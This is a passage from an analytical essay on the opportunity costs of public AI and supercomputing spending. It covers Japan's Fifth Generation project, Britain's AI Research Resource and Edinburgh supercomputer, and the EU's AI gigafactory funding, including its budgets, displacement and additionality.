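Firms such as Fujitsu, along with the national laboratories and the telephone company, lent the institute its researchers. A few hundred people could not have raised engineers' pay across an industry of that size, so the wage effect that Goolsbee found in American defence research is very unlikely here. The employers gave up whatever work these engineers would otherwise have done for them. The ministry's evaluators named no company project that stopped for lack of these engineers, but they did not consider the question. There is no evidence that the loans displaced company research, but no study has ruled it out.

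The firms got their engineers back with new skills and foreign contacts. The evaluation committee quotes Gilles Kahn, of the French research institute INRIA, who said that before the project Europeans could see Japan's technology but not the faces of its researchers. If the firms regarded lending their engineers partly as training, their loss was smaller than the engineers' salaries would indicate.

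Nakamura, Watanabe and Ouchi (2000) looked for gains to the companies by comparing six large electrical firms that had taken part in the ministry's recent computer projects with eighteen that had not, using data for 1982 to 1999. When the participants raised their research spending, their patent applications rose by more than those of the other firms. In three of the six, sales also rose with the knowledge accumulated in the projects, although the effect weakened over time. One of the three had at first absorbed everything it could from the projects, but gained less as it caught up with its rivals.

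These results are weak evidence that the Fifth Generation project helped. The ministry may have picked firms that were already more inclined to patent, and the analysis combines the project with two others, one on supercomputers and one on processing incomplete information. More patents per yen spent on research also do not show crowding in, because the firms may not have spent more of their own money.

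### Other uses of the ministry's money

MITI paid for several other computing projects in the same years. It ran a supercomputer project from 1981 to 1989, and from 1985 it supported Sigma, a scheme to spread good programming tools among software companies. Neither Kahaner's summary nor the official evaluation mentions a project that the ministry cut or refused in order to pay for the Fifth Generation. The project may still have displaced other spending, since Furukawa describes the yearly negotiations with the Ministry of Finance as strenuous, but any such displacement is undocumented.

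*Japanese Cooperative R&D Projects in Software Technology* (Cusumano, 1989) describes more than twenty years of similar projects by the ministry, and their record gives some idea of what else the money might have bought.

| Project | Years | Funding (¥ billion) | Result by 1989 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan Software Company | 1966–72 | 2 | Failed to produce a common programming language |
| Pattern recognition | 1971–80 | 22 | Address readers for the post office, sharper displays |
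| Software Production Technology | 1976–81 | 7.5 | About 20 tools, which few firms used |
| Software Maintenance Engineering | 1981–86 | 5 | Tools not good enough to spread widely |
| Sigma | 1985–90 | 25, including private money | Still testing |

If the ministry would otherwise have funded more software tools, Japan gave up very little, because most of the ministry's software tool projects failed. Cusumano blames poor planning, disagreements over aims, and technology that changed during the work. The Software Production Technology project, for instance, built tools for batch programs just as programmers were moving to interactive terminals.

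Pattern recognition is a more promising alternative. The pattern recognition project cost less than half as much as the Fifth Generation, and Toshiba and Fujitsu turned parts of it into products. It also worked on images, which the Fifth Generation later abandoned. But its researchers had a narrow task, reading Japanese characters, and the post office as a customer. With another ¥54 billion, researchers might not have found other tasks as suitable.

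### The AI research that Japan did not pursue

Critics have said since the 1980s that the ministry should not have relied entirely on logic. Philip Treleaven, a computer scientist at University College London, replied in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project* (1992) that the planners had no other choice, because neural networks were "a good seven years away".

That was true of neural networks as a practical tool, but not as a subject of research. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima, of the broadcaster NHK's laboratories in Tokyo, published a layered neural network that recognised handwritten characters. Its design influenced the image recognition systems of the 2010s. The planners could therefore have paid for a small neural network programme alongside logic programming, to keep a second method available. It would probably not have produced a useful product by 1992, because computers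 were too slow and there were no large training datasets.

The project did not take money from Fukushima's work at NHK, which was funded by licence fees. It may have drawn students and university researchers towards logic, where the equipment and foreign visitors were, but neither Nakamura and colleagues nor the ministry's evaluators examined this. Displacement is documented within the project, where work on logic and parallel machines replaced work on speech and images.

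The ministry soon turned to other methods. In 1992 it started the Real World Computing programme to work on handling incomplete and contradictory information, which is hard to do with logic. Treleaven thought its plan was almost the Fifth Generation plan with "logic" changed to "neural networks", and he meant the comparison as praise for the earlier plan.

### Evaluations by friends of the project

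In June 1992 several foreign computer scientists wrote evaluations of the project. Wolfgang Bibel, of the Technical University of Darmstadt, called it "an outstanding success" in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project* (1992). He thought it had shown that engineers could design machines and software together on the basis of logic, that parallel processing brought enormous gains, and that programmers worked more efficiently in logic. Treleaven also called the project a major success, but chiefly for its effects on software research in Japan and on how governments organised research. He valued the original plan most, because its writers had gathered the best information from around the world and passed it on to Japanese companies.

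Both men knew the project from the inside or had long followed it with sympathy. By his own account, Bibel had shared the vision of the project's future director, Kazuhiro Fuchi, since 1979, gave an invited lecture at its first conference in 1981, and spent two weeks at the institute in 1990. Hervé Gallaire, another of the evaluators, was known for applying logic to databases. People with these backgrounds were well placed to judge the technical work but unlikely to conclude that logic had been the wrong choice.

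The ministry's own evaluators went further, writing in March 1993 that the project had opened a new generation of computers. They conceded in the same report that many problems remained before anyone could build full-scale practical systems. Yuji Yamadori, a director of the computing centre that had planned the project, was more restrained. He wrote, in a passage Kahaner reprints, that the project had achieved its objectives "to a certain extent".

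Some of the technical claims needed an outside check. For example, the evaluators reported that a team wrote a complicated circuit simulator in about three person-months, less than a tenth of the effort older methods required. This would be a large benefit if it held for ordinary programmers, but the team members were experts in a language their own institute had designed, and the report does not describe a trial in which a comparable team wrote the same program in another language.

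None of these evaluations compares the project's benefits with its ¥54 billion cost or with another use of the money. Evidence that a parallel machine runs a theorem prover hundreds of times faster than a workstation does not establish that the ministry should have built the machine.

### Whether commercial success was ever the aim

Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, reject the usual view that the project failed. They argue that improving Japan's industrial competitiveness "was never the goal", and that the ministry wanted to fund basic research that would benefit the whole world. They judge the project by its influence on academic research, its benefits to other countries and its support for work that companies would have neglected because rivals could copy the results. By those standards, they consider it a success. They add that the research it started continued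 without government money, which is unusual. The ministry's own research institute first published the study in 1995.

The planning documents support part of their argument. The planners wanted to move from catching up with foreign companies to contributing to science, and the ministry published the results for both foreigners and Japanese. It even planned to let foreign companies use the patents for free, according to Tech Monitor.

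But the *Preliminary Report on Study and Research on Fifth-Generation Computers 1979-1980* (1981) contradicts the word "never". It was published by the Japan Information Processing Development Center (JIPDEC), which ran the planning committee's secretariat. The ministry's Electronics Policy Division was the organiser. The report says the project will help the Japanese computer industry develop more creative technology and give the country "a means of bargaining power". It lists meeting international competition among the roles of computers in the 1990s, alongside international cooperation. It also predicts that fifth generation computers will be in wide use by then, raising productivity in farming, fishing, distribution and public services, saving energy and helping the country care for an ageing population.

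The project's aims in 1981 therefore included both basic research for the world and wide practical use. It achieved much of the basic research but almost none of the practical use. Nakamura and Shibuya's claim is better supported if they mean that the ministry did not expect to sell a product after ten years, since it planned only a prototype.

Their standard also changes who should pay. If the benefits go mostly to foreign universities, Japanese taxpayers receive only a fraction of them. Companies would not have paid for such research, so its additionality was probably high. That is a reasonable case for public money, but it does not show that the research was worth ¥54 billion.

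### The chip project that worked

The ministry had a famous success to copy, a joint project on VLSI chips that it ran from 1976 to 1980 with Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric, NEC and Toshiba. The companies paid more than half of the project's cost of about ¥70 billion. The government provided roughly ¥30 billion, less than it spent on the Fifth Generation.

It began in the spring of 1974, when officials and computer executives received an anonymous 40-to-50-page document on IBM's plans, as Tani recounts in *The VLSI National Project*. IBM had had to explain its strategy in court after Telex, a smaller company, sued it under antitrust law, and some details leaked. They included a plan to develop a chip that stored a million bits by 1980 and use it in the next generation of computers. Japanese firms feared they would be unable to compete.

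So the five companies knew roughly what they had to make and by when. They already made chips and computers, so they could use better manufacturing methods as soon as they had them. They sent researchers to a joint laboratory, where managers had to persuade employees of rival firms to work together, and did much of the remaining work in their own laboratories. In the 1980s Japanese companies came to dominate the world market for memory chips.

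The ministry's contribution to that success is less certain. Firms that feared for their survival would have funded much of the research themselves, so each yen of public funding probably added well under a yen of research spending. The firms also benefited from large investments in factories that the project did not pay for. Still, the joint laboratory may have kept the five firms from each having to solve the same basic problems.

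The Fifth Generation project copied the organisation of the VLSI project, including the engineers on loan from competing firms, but it had no known product or waiting buyer. Its planners tried to guess what computers should do ten years later. The companies did not have to pay for the research, so their willingness to take part was little evidence that they believed in it.

### What other governments spent in reply

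Japan's announcement of the project in 1981 alarmed its competitors, who had watched Japanese companies take over much of the market in cars and consumer electronics. The US Department of Defense made the largest response by a single country, spending $1 billion on its Strategic Computing Initiative between 1983 and 1993, more than twice the cost of the Japanese project. The programme funded chips, parallel computers and AI software for planned uses such as a self-driving vehicle.

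Britain sent a delegation to Tokyo in October 1981 and then set up the Alvey programme, which ran from 1984 to 1990 and cost about £350 million. The government paid £200 million and industry the rest. In 1984 the European Community started ESPRIT, which funded joint research by companies and universities in different countries. Its first phase had a budget of about 1.5 billion ECU, the Community's accounting currency, half of it public money. The $5.6 billion figure in some accounts of ESPRIT probably includes a later phase and the companies' half.

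Fear of Japan explains only part of this spending. The Pentagon had supported AI since the 1960s, and European governments had worried about IBM for as long as Japan's government had. But Japan's plan helped officials get the money approved, as Sputnik had helped NASA. Part of the project's opportunity cost may therefore have fallen on taxpayers in other countries, whose governments were responding to a threat that never materialised.

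American companies also responded with their own money, founding the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, a joint research company in Texas. Asia Business Daily attributes an institute in Texas to the US government, but this corporation was a private consortium. It is therefore a rare case of a public programme in one country crowding in private research in another.

Later assessments of the programs launched in response to the Japanese project resemble those of the project itself. In their history of Strategic Computing, Alex Roland and Philip Shiman concluded that it advanced several technologies but failed to combine them into the machine intelligence it had promised. Evaluators from the universities of Sussex and Manchester found that Alvey had produced good research and got companies and universities to cooperate, but had not made the British industry competitive. Reviewers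 of ESPRIT also praised its cross-border cooperation.

Treleaven regarded that cooperation as the Fifth Generation's main effect outside Japan. Before 1981, he wrote, European companies and universities had little contact with each other even within the same country, and almost none across borders. Governments could have funded joint research more cheaply without a race against Japan, but Treleaven's point is that they had not done so.

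## Britain's public AI supercomputers

More than thirty years after the Alvey programme ended, the British government is again spending heavily on computing, this time mainly on machines. The money goes to two programmes. The AI Research Resource is a group of supercomputers with chips suited to AI, and universities, public bodies and start-ups can use them free. Its first two machines are Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol and Dawn at the University of Cambridge. The other programme is the national supercomputer at the University of Edinburgh, a general-purpose machine that scientists use to simulate clouds, wind farms and nuclear reactors. Ministers often add the two together, so their totals for public computing include a lot of science that has little to do with AI.

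### A plan cancelled and restored

In March 2023, an independent review recommended that the government start building an exascale supercomputer immediately and have it running by 2026. Exascale means a billion billion calculations a second, about fifty times the speed of ARCHER2, the supercomputer that opened in Edinburgh in 2021. The Conservative government then announced £800 million for an exascale machine in Edinburgh and £500 million to expand the AI Research Resource. In August 2024, a month after winning the general election, Labour shelved both.

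Labour ministers said that the Conservatives had promised this £1.3 billion without setting the money aside. Conservatives replied that the department's plans had included it. *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) notes that the two sides argued over the Edinburgh machine for a long time. Both accounts may be partly true. The Treasury had fixed departmental budgets only up to March 2025, and most of the bills would have arrived after that. A minister could therefore have intended to buy the machines before any department had a budget for them.

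Officials describe the cancellation as a matter of affordability. *DSIT's investment in research infrastructure* (2026), by the National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog, attributes it to "short-term affordability challenges". Sir Ian Chapman runs UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the agency that distributes most of the government's science budget. He told MPs there had not been enough "fiscal headroom", according to the Public Accounts Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), though he took the job a year after the decision.

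The government had money for research in general. The Science and Technology Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2024) records that Peter Kyle, the science secretary, told the House of Lords committee in November 2024 that the chancellor had just raised his department's research budget by 8.5% after inflation. On spending of about £12.6 billion, that is roughly £1 billion in a single year, more than the total planned cost of the Edinburgh machine. Much of the increase may already have been promised elsewhere, but ministers had some choice and ranked other things above the supercomputer.

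In June 2025 the government restored £750 million to build a supercomputer in Edinburgh and run it for five years. A month later it promised more than £1 billion to make the AI Research Resource twenty times larger by 2030. In April 2026 a minister told Parliament in a written answer that the whole plan would cost up to £2 billion by 2030 (Department for Science, Innovation & Technology, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). That maximum is about 50% more than the sum Labour had shelved. In June 2026 UKRI was still preparing to choose the hardware for Edinburgh.

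Britain had a treaty partner to consider with Concorde but none here, so cancelling the first machine had little direct cost. The University of Edinburgh had already spent £31 million on a building for it, which the replacement can use. The university had also paid for a 30-megawatt grid connection. A new connection can take several years, and the National Audit Office reports that the replacement could not start in 2027 without the existing one. The early work therefore had option value, because for a small part of the full price it let the government cancel the first machine and later go ahead with a replacement.

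The delay is the larger loss. The new machine should start in December 2027 and open to researchers early in 2028, at least a year later than the 2023 review recommended. Postponing £800 million of spending by a year is worth about £23 million at a 3% discount rate, and newer chips do more work for the same money. But researchers lose at least a year's use of a much faster computer. The new budget is £50 million lower than the old one, but this is not a saving, because the machine will reach exascale only in the best case.

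### The thirteen-month gap

ARCHER2 was due to close in November 2026, thirteen months before its replacement starts. The auditors concluded that the department and UKRI had both acted too slowly. Reviews in 2021 and 2023 had asked for a plan to replace existing machines, but the government did not publish one until July 2025.

Delay matters more for supercomputers than for most scientific equipment, because they last about five years and other countries' machines overtake them throughout that time. ARCHER2 opened eighteen months late as the 22nd fastest in the world. It would have ranked 13th if it had opened on time, and by the time of the audit it had fallen to 88th. Isambard-AI slipped from 11th to 15th in the year to November 2026.

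Chapman told MPs that users should not notice a gap. UKRI has paid for several smaller machines, and he expected them to provide more capacity from November than ARCHER2 had. One of them, Mary Coombs at the Daresbury laboratory in Cheshire, roughly matches ARCHER2. But even with more total capacity, some scientists may not get a suitable machine. A climate model written for thousands of processors of one kind may run badly on another kind until programmers rewrite it.

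### Where the infrastructure money went

UKRI spent £1.17 billion on research infrastructure in 2024–25, a category that includes laboratories, ships and databases as well as computers. The National Audit Office breaks this spending down as follows, in millions of pounds at 2024–25 prices.

| Budget line | 2022–23 | 2023–24 | 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research councils' laboratories and equipment | 444 | 421 | 379 |
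| English universities' facilities | 243 | 240 | 249 |
| Older large projects | 198 | 190 | 227 |
| Infrastructure Fund (new large projects) | 65 | 150 | 248 |
| Digital infrastructure | 18 | 23 | 48 |
| Cutting carbon emissions | 6 | 16 | 20 |
| Total | 975 | 1,040 | 1,171 |

The research councils' own budgets for laboratories and equipment fell by £65 million, or 15%, in two years. Spending on digital infrastructure grew by only £30 million, while the Infrastructure Fund grew by £183 million. Nearly half of the money approved from that fund goes to four projects, including a plant science centre, an X-ray facility and a store of medical samples. If any spending in the table displaced the councils' equipment, these projects are more likely than computers to have done so. Total spending had been higher before 2022, reaching £1,465 million in one year, so it began to fall before the government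 bought any AI machines.

The table's digital line totals £89 million over three years, but Salmon puts the first stage of the AI Research Resource at £250 million. Most of that money must appear on another line or outside the table.

Computing takes a much larger share of UKRI's infrastructure spending from 2026. Chapman told MPs that UKRI had committed more than £5.5 billion to future infrastructure, of which over £2 billion was digital. That is more than a third, whereas the digital share over the three years in the table was about a tenth, even with the whole £250 million included.

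UKRI had wanted to spend the equivalent of £470 million a year through the Infrastructure Fund, but has allocated an average of £265 million a year from 2026–27 to 2029–30. Over four years the difference is about £820 million, more than the budget for the new Edinburgh machine. These figures are consistent with budget displacement, but the auditors do not say that UKRI cut the fund to pay for the machine. Ministers also made the Edinburgh commitment themselves, and without it the Treasury might have kept the money.

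### Cuts with other causes

UKRI's clearest act of displacement came in December 2025, when it dropped four projects it had already approved and announced. Two were British contributions to particle physics machines abroad, one was a national network for identifying molecules by their mass, and one was RUEDI, an instrument for observing chemical processes. AI had little to do with the decision. According to the National Audit Office, the Infrastructure Fund's budget was too small for everything UKRI had approved, and UKRI wanted room for projects it considered more important. These included a low-temperature facility that supports quantum technology. Chapman also listed a medical and biological imaging project and two clean energy projects among the projects given priority.

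Poor planning accounts for other losses. UKRI spent £46 million upgrading an aircraft for atmospheric research, then decided in February 2026 to stop flying it, partly because the running costs would have forced cuts to other environmental research. The 2021 business case had described the upgrade as "very low risk" before engineers had studied it in detail. The auditors found similar optimism in the plan for the John Innes Centre, the plant science project, where UKRI expects to pay £50 million more than it first approved for a smaller scheme. They criticised the supercomputer projects mainly for slow decisions, not optimistic business cases.

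The most public dispute of 2026 concerned physics and astronomy. The Science and Technology Facilities Council, which funds these subjects within UKRI, has a budget of £835 million in 2025–26 and £842 million at the end of the decade. If prices rise by 2% a year, the budget will buy about 7% less by then. In January 2026 UKRI alarmed physicists by asking grant holders to consider several levels of funding. Chapman said that the budget was flat and that the problem was the rising cost of existing activities. The committee's chairman, Sir Geoffrey Clifton-Brown, replied that a flat budget is a cut after inflation.

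UKRI then confirmed that it would keep the number of postdoctoral researchers in particle physics, astrophysics and nuclear physics at its 2025–26 level until it makes final decisions, according to the Public Accounts Committee's *Letter from UK Research and Innovation* (2026). This commitment protects jobs more than equipment or running time.

AI did not cause the rise in the physics council's costs, but UKRI's total budget is growing while the council's is not. UKRI's budget is £9.2 billion in 2026–27, according to Woollacott (2026) in *UK government urged to take stakes in publicly-funded tech firms*, and will average about £9.8 billion over the following three years. Keeping the physics budget level with 2% inflation would take roughly £60 million more in the final year. If UKRI spreads its £2 billion for digital infrastructure over four years, an eighth of one year's infrastructure spending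 would cover that.

Physics is therefore a reasonable measure of the computers' opportunity cost in other science, but this does not prove that they crowded physics out. UKRI could have found the same £60 million in the £7.4 billion it will spend over four years on helping companies grow, or in any other part of its budget.

### Repairs as the alternative

Money for a new supercomputer could instead be spent on repairing laboratories. The funding body estimates that English universities would need about £5.6 billion to restore their research facilities to full working order. The physics council has its own backlog of £360 million and spends about £6 million a year on maintenance. In 2023, it judged 45% of its estate to be in an unacceptable condition.

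Comparing the £2 billion for computing with this backlog is more informative than most such comparisons, because the government classes all UKRI spending as capital, including day-to-day maintenance. UKRI can therefore move money between new computers and building repairs more easily than most public bodies can.

Chapman argued that the £5.6 billion overstates the need, because UKRI would not want to repair everything. Some of the equipment is twenty years old and no longer worth keeping. That is sensible, but he gave no smaller figure. The auditors recommended that UKRI develop better ways to compare the merits of new infrastructure, maintenance and research grants.

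UKRI is also reducing a fund that universities use for buildings and equipment, and will restrict part of it to maintenance, according to Salmon's *UKRI responds on research infrastructure*. Universities UK, which represents universities, told MPs that the fund was too small to stop the backlog from growing. The fund's decline coincides with the growth in computing. But a backlog this large takes many years of neglect to build up, so the AI supercomputers can at most slow its reduction from now on.

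### What Isambard-AI has produced

The government announced £225 million for Isambard-AI in 2023. Isambard-AI has about 5,448 Nvidia chips, and Dawn has 1,024 Intel chips. The two opened fully as a national service in July 2025. According to Contracts Finder (2025), the government's register of public contracts, the department paid the consultancy London Economics £265,224 to evaluate them under a contract that ended in March 2026. The consultants could therefore observe at most nine months of full service, which is too short for most research to reach publication.

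The consultants who evaluated the first stage judged it a success. According to Salmon's summary of the evaluation, 43 universities ran 414 projects, and the speed of construction was "remarkable" for a government scheme. A large majority of the users surveyed thought the benefits outweighed the effort of getting access, and about two-fifths said access had led to new innovations, products or services. Capacity was sufficient during the period studied, but the consultants saw signs of a shortage as start-ups backed by the government's Sovereign AI fund received time on the machines.

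Demand figures can overstate the value of the computing because users pay nothing. A scientist offered free hours will accept them for a project worth far less than the hours cost to provide. Heavy use, which the Soviet computer centres also had in 1985, does not show that the work is valuable.

Surveys can help measure additionality if they ask users whether they could have done the work without the supercomputer. Users know things outsiders don't, such as whether their university has spare chips or whether a cloud company quoted a price they couldn't afford. But they also want the machine to stay open, which gives them a reason to answer no. And a physicist who truthfully says she could not have trained a particular model without it may still have had another project almost as good.

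A better test would compare successful applicants with those the selection panel narrowly rejected. Suppose 80 of 100 successful applicants say they could not have done the work otherwise, but 40 of 100 rejected applicants with similar scores do theirs elsewhere. Additionality would then be about 60%, not 80%. The evaluators could hardly have run this test while capacity met demand, but it becomes possible as places get scarcer.

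A companion study of British public investment in AI computing more broadly estimates a return of £6 for every pound of public money. If only 40% of the benefits were additional, and the estimate did not already allow for this, the return would fall to £2.40. Including the cost of taxation at the American rate of 1.25 would reduce it to £1.92. The benefits would still exceed the cost after both corrections, but they might not if the study's forecast of the research itself is wrong. The National Audit Office found that UKRI does not rely mainly on such ratios to choose between projects, because the benefits of any one research facility are hard to forecast.

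Start-ups raise a different problem. Emran Mian, the department's most senior official, told MPs that computing is often by far the largest cost for an AI start-up and that free access removes it. If the company would otherwise have rented chips from a cloud provider, the public machine has only replaced private spending. In October 2026 the Public Accounts Committee urged UKRI to take more equity stakes in the companies it funds, as Woollacott reports. This would give taxpayers a share in any success but would not change additionality.

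### One large machine or many smaller ones

Critics of flagship computers argue that one very large machine takes money from many smaller ones that would serve more people. But a large machine can run hundreds of small jobs at once, as well as large jobs that are hard to split across several small machines because the chips have to exchange data constantly over very fast links. UKRI concluded several years ago that some scientific questions could be answered only with an exascale system. Large sites also make better use of scarce grid connections and specialist staff.

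The evidence on demand favours smaller machines. Technopolis, a consultancy that studied the subject for the government, found that almost half of the users it surveyed relied on local or private clusters. The true share may be higher, because the survey mainly reached people who already used national facilities. Technopolis also found that research involving AI had grown fastest in the arts and humanities, by more than 200% in five years. Few researchers in subjects such as history need 5,000 chips at once. Technopolis expected future demand to be spread across many subjects.

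Buying one machine at a time also makes gaps more likely. Instead of spending £750 million every five years, the government could spend £150 million every year on a smaller machine. When the oldest retired, four others would still be running, and each purchase would include newer chips. This would be closer to the small, staged investments that Christoph recommends for AI budgets. But Britain would never own a machine near the top of the world rankings. Researchers with the largest computing problems would have to use foreign machines, such as Jupiter in Germany, which is already open to them through a European partnership.

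So far, spending on the large machines does not seem to have deprived the small ones of funding. UKRI has kept the core funding for Mary Coombs and paid for other machines to cover the loss of ARCHER2, although in June 2026 it had not decided the future of a programme at Daresbury that helps companies adopt AI. If former ARCHER2 users do nearly as much good work on scattered machines during the thirteen-month gap, it will be harder to justify spending ten times as much on the next national computer as on the last.

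### Domestic computing as insurance

The other main argument for public machines is that a foreign government could cut off the alternatives. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic, an American AI company, to withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned on 1 July (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, 2026). Days later the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee warned that British scientists could lose access to AI and other technologies "at a whim" (Times Higher Education, *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access ‘at a whim’*, 2026). In June the committee had called dependence on foreign suppliers a weakness that adversaries could exploit (*Rewiring the state*, 2026).

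The withdrawal shows that the risk is real, but Isambard-AI would not have replaced the models that users lost, because a supercomputer supplies only the hardware to run them. Training Apertus, the Swiss model, took as much processor time as the whole of Isambard-AI could supply in about eleven weeks, and the withdrawal lasted less than three. Britain could have run an openly released model on the machine instead, if someone had already prepared it and it was good enough for the work.

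The public machines are also small compared with national demand. Technopolis estimated current demand at 33 to 40 billion chip-hours a year, of which Isambard-AI can supply about 48 million, or roughly 0.1%. That estimate looks too high, since it implies around four million chips running day and night. Even if demand were a tenth as large, Isambard-AI would cover little more than 1% of it. In a long cut-off, the government would have to reserve the machine for a few essential users, and its value as insurance would depend on the work they did.

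Protection against losing access to foreign computing costs less than the machines themselves, because researchers use them every day even if no cut-off occurs. The Edinburgh computer will cost about £150 million a year. If renting the same capacity abroad cost £120 million, the premium for protection would be £30 million a year. With a 10% chance of a cut-off each year, the computer would have to prevent a loss of £300 million each time to justify that premium. Nobody knows the real probability, and one withdrawal of nineteen days is not enough to estimate it.

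A ministry could protect against some risks more cheaply by storing tested copies of open models, signing contracts with suppliers in several countries, or relying more on the European machines. These measures would help if one company or government withdrew its service, but domestic hardware is safer if several withdraw at the same time.

Even domestic machines such as Isambard-AI and Dawn run on chips from American companies. If Washington blocked sales of these chips to Britain, the existing machines could keep working, but the government would have trouble replacing them after about five years. Mian told MPs that the expanded AI Research Resource will be able to use several kinds of chip, so that British companies can supply some of them. Those companies are still looking for their first large customer.

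## The European Union and Japan: capped budgets and borrowed money

There is no proof that Britain's spending on AI computers reduced funding for other science. The European Union's records are clearer because transfers are harder to hide in its budget. EU treaties require the budget to balance each year, and a seven-year plan caps each broad type of spending. New money for AI therefore has to come from other EU programmes or from the member states. Japan's government can issue bonds instead, which avoids cutting other ministries' funding for now but adds interest payments to later budgets.

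### From AI factories to gigafactories

The EU buys supercomputers through the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, a body in Luxembourg whose board includes the European Commission and 37 participating states, according to *AI Factories/AI Gigafactories* (2026). Since 2024 it has also set up AI factories, which combine an AI supercomputer with free help for start-ups and small firms. It was overseeing 19 by July 2026.

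The most powerful of EuroHPC's supercomputers, Jupiter in Germany, has roughly the computing power of 24,000 Nvidia H100s, a 2022 chip that EuroHPC uses as a unit of measurement. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) requires the planned AI gigafactories to have at least the equivalent of 75,000 H100s at a medium-sized site and 100,000 at a large one.

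The Commission announced its AI gigafactory scheme in February 2025 as a €20 billion plan for up to five sites, according to Digital Watch's *EU partners with EIB to support AI gigafactories*. By July 2026 it had grown to about €30 billion for up to seven sites. Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'*, reported that only about €1 billion of this was committed. *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026), an analysis by the digital policy think tank Open Future, breaks down the EU's own funding.

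| Source of money | € billion | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| EU budget to 2027 | 1 | Committed |
| EU budget from 2028 | 4 | Depends on the next seven-year plan |
| Member states | About 5 | Must at least match the EU's share |
| Private investors | 20 | A forecast |

### The budget lines that lost money

The EU had to change EuroHPC's legal mandate before it could support gigafactories. The European Commission's proposal, *amending Council Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2025), also gave EuroHPC new work on quantum technology. In its financial statement, the Commission promised not to increase total spending under the relevant budget heading. The money would come from three existing programmes: Horizon Europe, which funds research; Digital Europe, which helps bring new digital technology into use; and the digital part of the Connecting Europe Facility, which pays for networks.

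The statement lists the budget lines from which the Commission would take money. They include health research, climate and energy, research infrastructure, food and farming, clean aviation, hydrogen, railways, a cybersecurity centre and even the EU's partnership for developing chips.

This is documented budget displacement, but the list identifies only the programmes, not the projects they would have funded. When a health research line loses money, officials can invite fewer applications the following year, and the scientists who would have won a grant never find out. The loss was also modest. Horizon Europe spends roughly €13 billion a year, so it would have lost about 4% of its money over two years even if it had supplied the entire €1 billion. Some health and climate researchers will recover part of the loss as computing time.

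The AI factories had already delayed other work. In 2024, EuroHPC made room for them by rearranging that year's programme, moving unused funds and postponing some activities to 2025–27. The share of its operating budget that it committed fell from 83% to 72%, which the Commission attributed mainly to these changes.

The Commission did not carry out an impact assessment for the gigafactory proposal, arguing that the legal amendment was too narrow to need one. The spending was substantial, however, and without an assessment ministers had no official estimate of how the benefits of a gigafactory would compare with those of the health or climate research that would lose money.

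### Buying hours instead of buildings

The new law let governments support a gigafactory either by helping to pay for its equipment or by committing to buy computing time, and EuroHPC chose the second option. The EU can commit to purchases worth up to 17% of the cost of the computing equipment, or €680 million if the equipment costs €4 billion, and the participating states must at least match the EU's commitment. The companies must raise the full cost of the equipment themselves, and the governments start paying only after the site has passed its acceptance tests.

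Taxpayers therefore carry much less of the construction risk than they did with Concorde, whose manufacturers could pass overruns on to the state. But they take on the risk that too few people will need the computing time. If governments buy €1.36 billion of hours and researchers find good uses for only half, €680 million will be wasted. EuroHPC scores bids partly on the price per chip-hour, but a low price does not ensure that the hours are used.

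The Commission hopes the guarantee will crowd in €20 billion of private investment. Open Future points out that gigafactories may also take global cloud companies as their main customers, and that these companies' services need not meet all of the scheme's conditions on European control. In work on a separate law, the Commission found that developers already lease much new European data centre space to Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Some of the private money might therefore have gone into European data centres anyway. If investors would have spent €12 billion of the €20 billion without the guarantee, the scheme would crowd in €8 billion, less than the public money behind it.

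EuroHPC's record with private partners gives some reason for caution. The 2021 law set a target of €900 million for in-kind contributions from its private members, who have consistently fallen short. The Commission expects gigafactory investment to far exceed the target. That would settle an old complaint from the European Parliament, but a company's spending can count towards the target even if the company would have spent the money without public funding.

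### Waiting for national budgets

Member states must match the EU's purchases, so a gigafactory can get only as much from the EU as national finance ministries will contribute. Agence Europe's *European Commission launches call for tenders to create several AI Gigafactories* reports that eighteen member states had signed the joint purchasing agreement when the call opened. The Portugal Brief's *Portugal Has Until 12 November to File Its Sines Bid* (2026) reports that Portugal offered up to €200 million for a site at Sines and that EuroHPC would match that sum. With each contribution covering 17% of the cost, the two would support about €1.2 billion of equipment. That may be enough to start a gigafactory, but Open Future puts the full cost of one at €4 billion to €5 billion or more.

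The European Commission has also encouraged states to draw on two EU funds. One is the cohesion budget, which mainly helps poorer regions, so using it for chips leaves less for those regions' other projects. The other is the recovery fund, which the EU created after the pandemic and financed by issuing bonds, so some European AI money can be borrowed too. But states had until the end of August 2026 to finish the work they were claiming for. The gigafactory call opened only a month before that, which left little time to use the recovery fund.

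The original deadline for bids was 12 November 2026. In October the Commission moved it to 3 December after receiving none, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). Companies rarely submit a bid of this size weeks early, so the absence of bids in October was weak evidence of a lack of interest. The next delay is more informative because it was meant to give all member states time to complete their budget procedures and commit money. On 5 November EuroHPC JU moved the deadline for medium-sized sites to 4 February 2027 but kept the 3 December deadline for large sites.

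Meanwhile, companies were still forming groups to bid. *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory* (Stan, 2026) describes one that includes Nokia and the telecoms company Telia and would link sites in Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden. EuroHPC JU planned selection for early 2027 and operation within 18 months (*The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call*, 2026). On that timetable, most of the public purchases would fall after 2027, under a budget that member states had not yet agreed when the call opened.

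### What the European auditors found

The European Court of Auditors, which checks EU spending, has reported on earlier AI and chip programmes. In May 2024 it criticised poor coordination between the EU and its members and weak monitoring of EU-funded projects, according to Agence Europe's *European Court of Auditors criticises Commission’s AI policy*. heise online's *EU Court of Auditors* adds that the investment targets were vague and out of date, and that the EU had not sped up AI investment enough to catch the world leaders. Vague targets make opportunity cost difficult to judge, because it is unclear how much the spending was supposed to achieve.

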